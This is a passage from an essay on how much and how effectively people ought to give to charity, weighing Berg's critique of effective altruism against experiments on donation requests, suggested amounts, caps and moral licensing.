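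MacAskill also suggests that research into how to do good deserves the attention, because philosophers have already spent so long on how much people must give. Berg answers that research helps nobody unless someone acts on it, and that far more people can give away a tenth of their income than can run a randomised trial. She also considers the conditional view that Pummer defends, on which you may keep your money but must give effectively if you give at all. This view would explain both the criticism of Geffen and the relaxed attitude to how much people give. But she objects that few people will be happy with it, because many non-consequentialists share Sinclair's doubts about having to do the most good, and most consequentialists don't think you may keep the rest of your money.

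One explanation for asking people to give only about a tenth of their income is that giving much more would alienate them from their own lives. Berg points out that good parents often spend well over a tenth of their earnings on their children without feeling alienated. But a mother whose child has had cancer may feel alienated by giving even a modest sum to control a parasitic disease she has no connection with. If alienation is a reason to ask people for less money, it is also a reason to be less strict about where they give it.

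Berg concludes that effective altruists should either demand more giving or demand less effectiveness, and that demanding less effectiveness would abandon what makes them effective altruists. She considers a compromise from Pummer, which she calls big altruism, that sometimes lets you support a cause you love if you give enough extra to do as much good as the standard gift would. If Olivia's standard gift is $12,000 and research on her mother's disease does half as much good per dollar as the best charity, she must give $24,000. If it does a tenth as much, she must give $120,000, her household's whole income. Berg makes the same point about the arts, so the compromise helps only people whose favourite causes are already fairly effective.

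The multiplier provides a better defence of the asymmetry than the six she considers. Sending $12,000 to a more effective charity usually requires very little sacrifice from the donor, whereas giving a second $12,000 leaves her $12,000 poorer. Anyone who thinks that the giver's sacrifice can override a duty to help should therefore expect morality to be stricter about redirecting the first $12,000 than about giving the second. The mother in Berg's example shows that switching can require sacrifice too, but for most donors it will be much smaller. This answers the complaint in the blog post *Morality Is Still Demanding* that people who call further giving supererogatory have offered no reason except convenience, but it doesn't establish the figure of 10%.

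The remaining defence of the figure is practical. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour isn't unreasonable just because 29 would have done as well. Similarly, a round, memorable share could be justified if it led people to give more than other shares would. Whether it does is a question for psychologists and economists.

### Whether asking for more raises more

Berg reports that the philosopher Ben Sachs suspects asking people to give a lot would raise more than asking for less, because people mostly live up to standards they accept and cheat only a little. Sachs's main evidence is an experiment in which people who could cheat on a test for small bonuses consistently did, but only by a small amount. Berg thinks this could equally support the opposite conclusion. If people will cheat once for ten cents, they may cheat much more, or refuse altogether, when a lifelong commitment costs them thousands.

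*Demanding the morally demanding* (Grodeck and Schoenegger, 2023) reports two online experiments, with 3,700 people altogether, on how moral arguments and demands affect giving. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households. Reading a moral argument about global poverty made people 11 percentage points more likely to give in the first experiment and 12 in the second, and raised the total given by 52% and 43%. The researchers also told some participants that they were "morally obligated" to give. This made no clear difference to how many people gave, so it didn't support the view that demands backfire or the view that they work. However, £1 is a small amount, and telling people they have a duty to give something is different from asking them for a tenth of their income.

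The researchers also described Giving What We Can to participants, telling some that its pledge was for 10% of income and others that it was for 1%. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated their chance of ever taking the pledge at 2.0 on average for 10% and 2.47 for 1%. Of those who read about 1%, 34 out of 601 clicked a link to learn more, compared with 21 out of 593 for 10%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. If every click were a pledge and everyone earned the same, asking for 10% would raise about six times as much as asking for 1%, because each person would give ten times as much and the number of givers would fall by less than half. But clicks are not pledges, and more people may later break a 10% pledge.

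Field trials with suggested amounts show why the total is hard to predict. In a trial summarised by the research centre J-PAL, Adena, Huck and Rasul varied the suggested gift in a mailing to 19,500 opera visitors in Munich. Suggestions raised the average gift but reduced the number of people who gave, and the money raised per letter didn't change significantly. Low suggestions may be riskier than high ones. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Suggesting Low Gift Amounts Can Drag Down Fundraising Results, Study Finds* describes a test in which visitors chose what to pay. They paid an average of $3.24 with no suggestion and $2.47 when the choice was a cent or whatever they wished. A suggestion of $5 raised payments only slightly.

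An upper limit might even encourage giving. *Do Donation Ceilings Increase Contributions?* (Cochard, Peterlé and Tisserand, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment with 210 participants, in which capping donations made people both more likely to give and more generous. The cap worked at least as well as a suggested amount. The experiment was small and tested only single gifts, so it doesn't show that the rabbis' limit of a fifth raises more for the poor than an unlimited duty would. But it is a reason not to assume that a cap must reduce giving.

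None of these studies compares how much people give over a lifetime when asked for different percentages. They provide some support for asking for a substantial share of income instead of a token one, but almost none for choosing 10% over 8% or 15%.

### Whether people treat good deeds as a licence

A fixed share could also do harm if people who had paid it felt free to behave worse afterwards. Psychologists call this effect of a good deed moral licensing. They call the opposite pattern, in which one good deed leads to another, moral consistency.

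Benoît Monin and Dale Miller ran the best-known early experiments, published in 2001. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes two of them. In the first, participants judged statements about women that were either blatantly sexist, and so easy to reject, or milder. They then said whether a job in a stereotypically male trade would suit a man or a woman better. Men who had been able to reject blatant sexism were more inclined to favour a man. In the second, participants chose among five job applicants, and the outstanding applicant was a white woman, a Black man or a white man, depending on the group. Participants offered an outstanding woman or Black man later expressed stronger preferences for men or for white people, respectively, in another hiring decision. The proposed explanation is that people who have shown they aren't prejudiced worry less about seeming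 prejudiced.

Researchers usually report the size of such effects as d or g, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores. An effect of 0.31 means that the average person in the licensed group behaves worse than about 62% of the comparison group. Monin and Miller found an effect of 0.87 among men in the experiment with sexist statements, and a large replication by several laboratories found 0.14 for men and women together. Xiao and colleagues repeated the job-applicant experiment with 932 Americans. The effect was close to zero in the race scenario, between 0.02 and 0.08. In the gender scenario it was between 0.38 and 0.50, but in the opposite direction from the one licensing predicts, as people who had been offered an outstanding woman were less inclined to favour a man.

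Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin reported in 2009 that people who wrote about their own good traits then gave less to charity. Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues tried to reproduce this with 105 students, 150 students and 940 people online, and failed each time (*Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, 2014).

Early meta-analyses gave more support to moral licensing. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated an effect of 0.31. *Moral licensing* (Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch, 2017) estimated almost the same effect. But studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, which inflates the average. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) corrected for this with two methods. One reduced the effect to 0.18 and the other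 to −0.05, a very small effect towards moral consistency.

In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), a team of students and teachers at Berkeley, avoided the problem by repeating about 22 studies drawn at random from the literature. They ran them online with two and a half times as many participants. Of the original findings, 73% had shown licensing. In the new data, 8% showed licensing, 20% showed consistency and 72% showed neither. Three of the five findings of consistency were about charitable giving. A typical original study had only an 11% chance of detecting an effect of the size the replications found, because it had so few participants.

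Part of the idea would still hold if, as Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, people who have earned a good reputation can get away with behaving slightly worse in front of the same audience. Licensing should then disappear when nobody is watching, as in most online experiments. They combined 115 experiments with a total of 21,770 participants and found an overall effect of 0.21, which fell to about zero after correction for publication bias. They then grouped the results by who could see what participants did.

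| Who was watching | Effects | Participants | Before correction | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Others were present but not watching | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Somebody saw the participant's choices | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

The contrast is striking, but the bottom row is based on 546 people, and its corrected estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.79. The experiments also differed in other ways, so being watched may not explain the contrast. Finding out would require a much larger experiment that randomly assigns people to be watched or not.

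In an online experiment in *Moral Regulation in Sequential Decisions* (Galmarini, Gamba and Martínez-Macías, 2026), people divided money fairly or unfairly with someone else, then learned whether their choice or chance had determined the other person's payment. Among those who chose fairly, the ones whose choice had counted gave less to charity afterwards. That looks like licensing in the setting where Rotella and colleagues would expect the least of it.

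*The Price of Conscience*, presented at a conference in August 2026, uses years of survey data on American households. Religious people gave more to religious causes when they drank more, and environmentalists gave more to environmental causes when they bought more petrol. This suggests that people make up for lapses, which is the reverse of licensing but fits the same idea of a moral balance. Because the data follow the same people over time, fixed differences between them can't explain the pattern. Changes in their lives still could, since a good year at work, for example, might increase both luxury spending and donations.

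Even when moral licensing leads people to give less after an earlier gift, they may give more in total. Grieder, Schmitz and Schubert (2021), in *Asking to give*, found that participants who had already donated gave less when asked again. But according to UniDistance Suisse's *Net effects of moral licensing*, they still gave more over the two requests than people with the same money but only one chance to donate. A charity worried about licensing would therefore be wrong to stop at one request.

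### Whether they may

Even if every one of these experiments had found a large effect, it would not follow that a past good deed permits anyone to do less now, because people often do things they are not permitted to do. Finding no licensing at all would not show that they lack permission either. Someone who has given up every free evening for a year may be entitled to refuse the next request, even if people like her never refuse.

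Psychologists also use "licensing" for acts that are morally very different. Hiring a Black applicant doesn't give anyone permission to discriminate later, and no theory of past sacrifice implies that it does. Those theories imply only that giving up a lot can strengthen a person's permission to refuse further sacrifices to help others. A participant who gives less to a second charity after giving to a first could be using that permission, or could have decided in advance to give $5 in total and already given $3.

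In the original experiments, many of the acts that produced licensing, such as imagining an afternoon of volunteering or writing warmly about oneself, required no sacrifice. If these acts do make people less generous, those people are making a mistake even on the most lenient view of what past giving permits. Donnelly and colleagues mention an earlier finding that good deeds lead to licensing when they require no sacrifice and to consistent good behaviour when they do. If that held up, people would mainly be excusing themselves from giving when they had made no sacrifice to justify it, but the poor record of replications makes the finding unwise to rely on.

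The psychology is more useful to Olivia as a check on her own reasoning. If she has given her $12,000 and feels that a neighbour's trouble is no longer her concern, she might wonder whether that feeling reflects a real limit or just her good opinion of herself. The evidence gives her little reason to think that private giving distorts her judgement. She has slightly more reason for care if everybody knows about the gift, and Giving What We Can asks people to pledge publicly because it hopes others will follow. None of these experiments followed people who had pledged, so they don't show whether a public pledge makes people less helpful in the rest of their lives.

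Whether a past payment gives someone a reason to decline the next request may also depend on whose money it was. In the Quran, a known share of believers' wealth belongs by right to those who ask and those who go without. If that is true of zakat, a household that pays its $2,000 is handing over what it already owed, as in repaying a loan, and has a weak case for counting the payment as a sacrifice when it is next asked to give. Someone who gives $2,000 that was fully her own has a stronger case.
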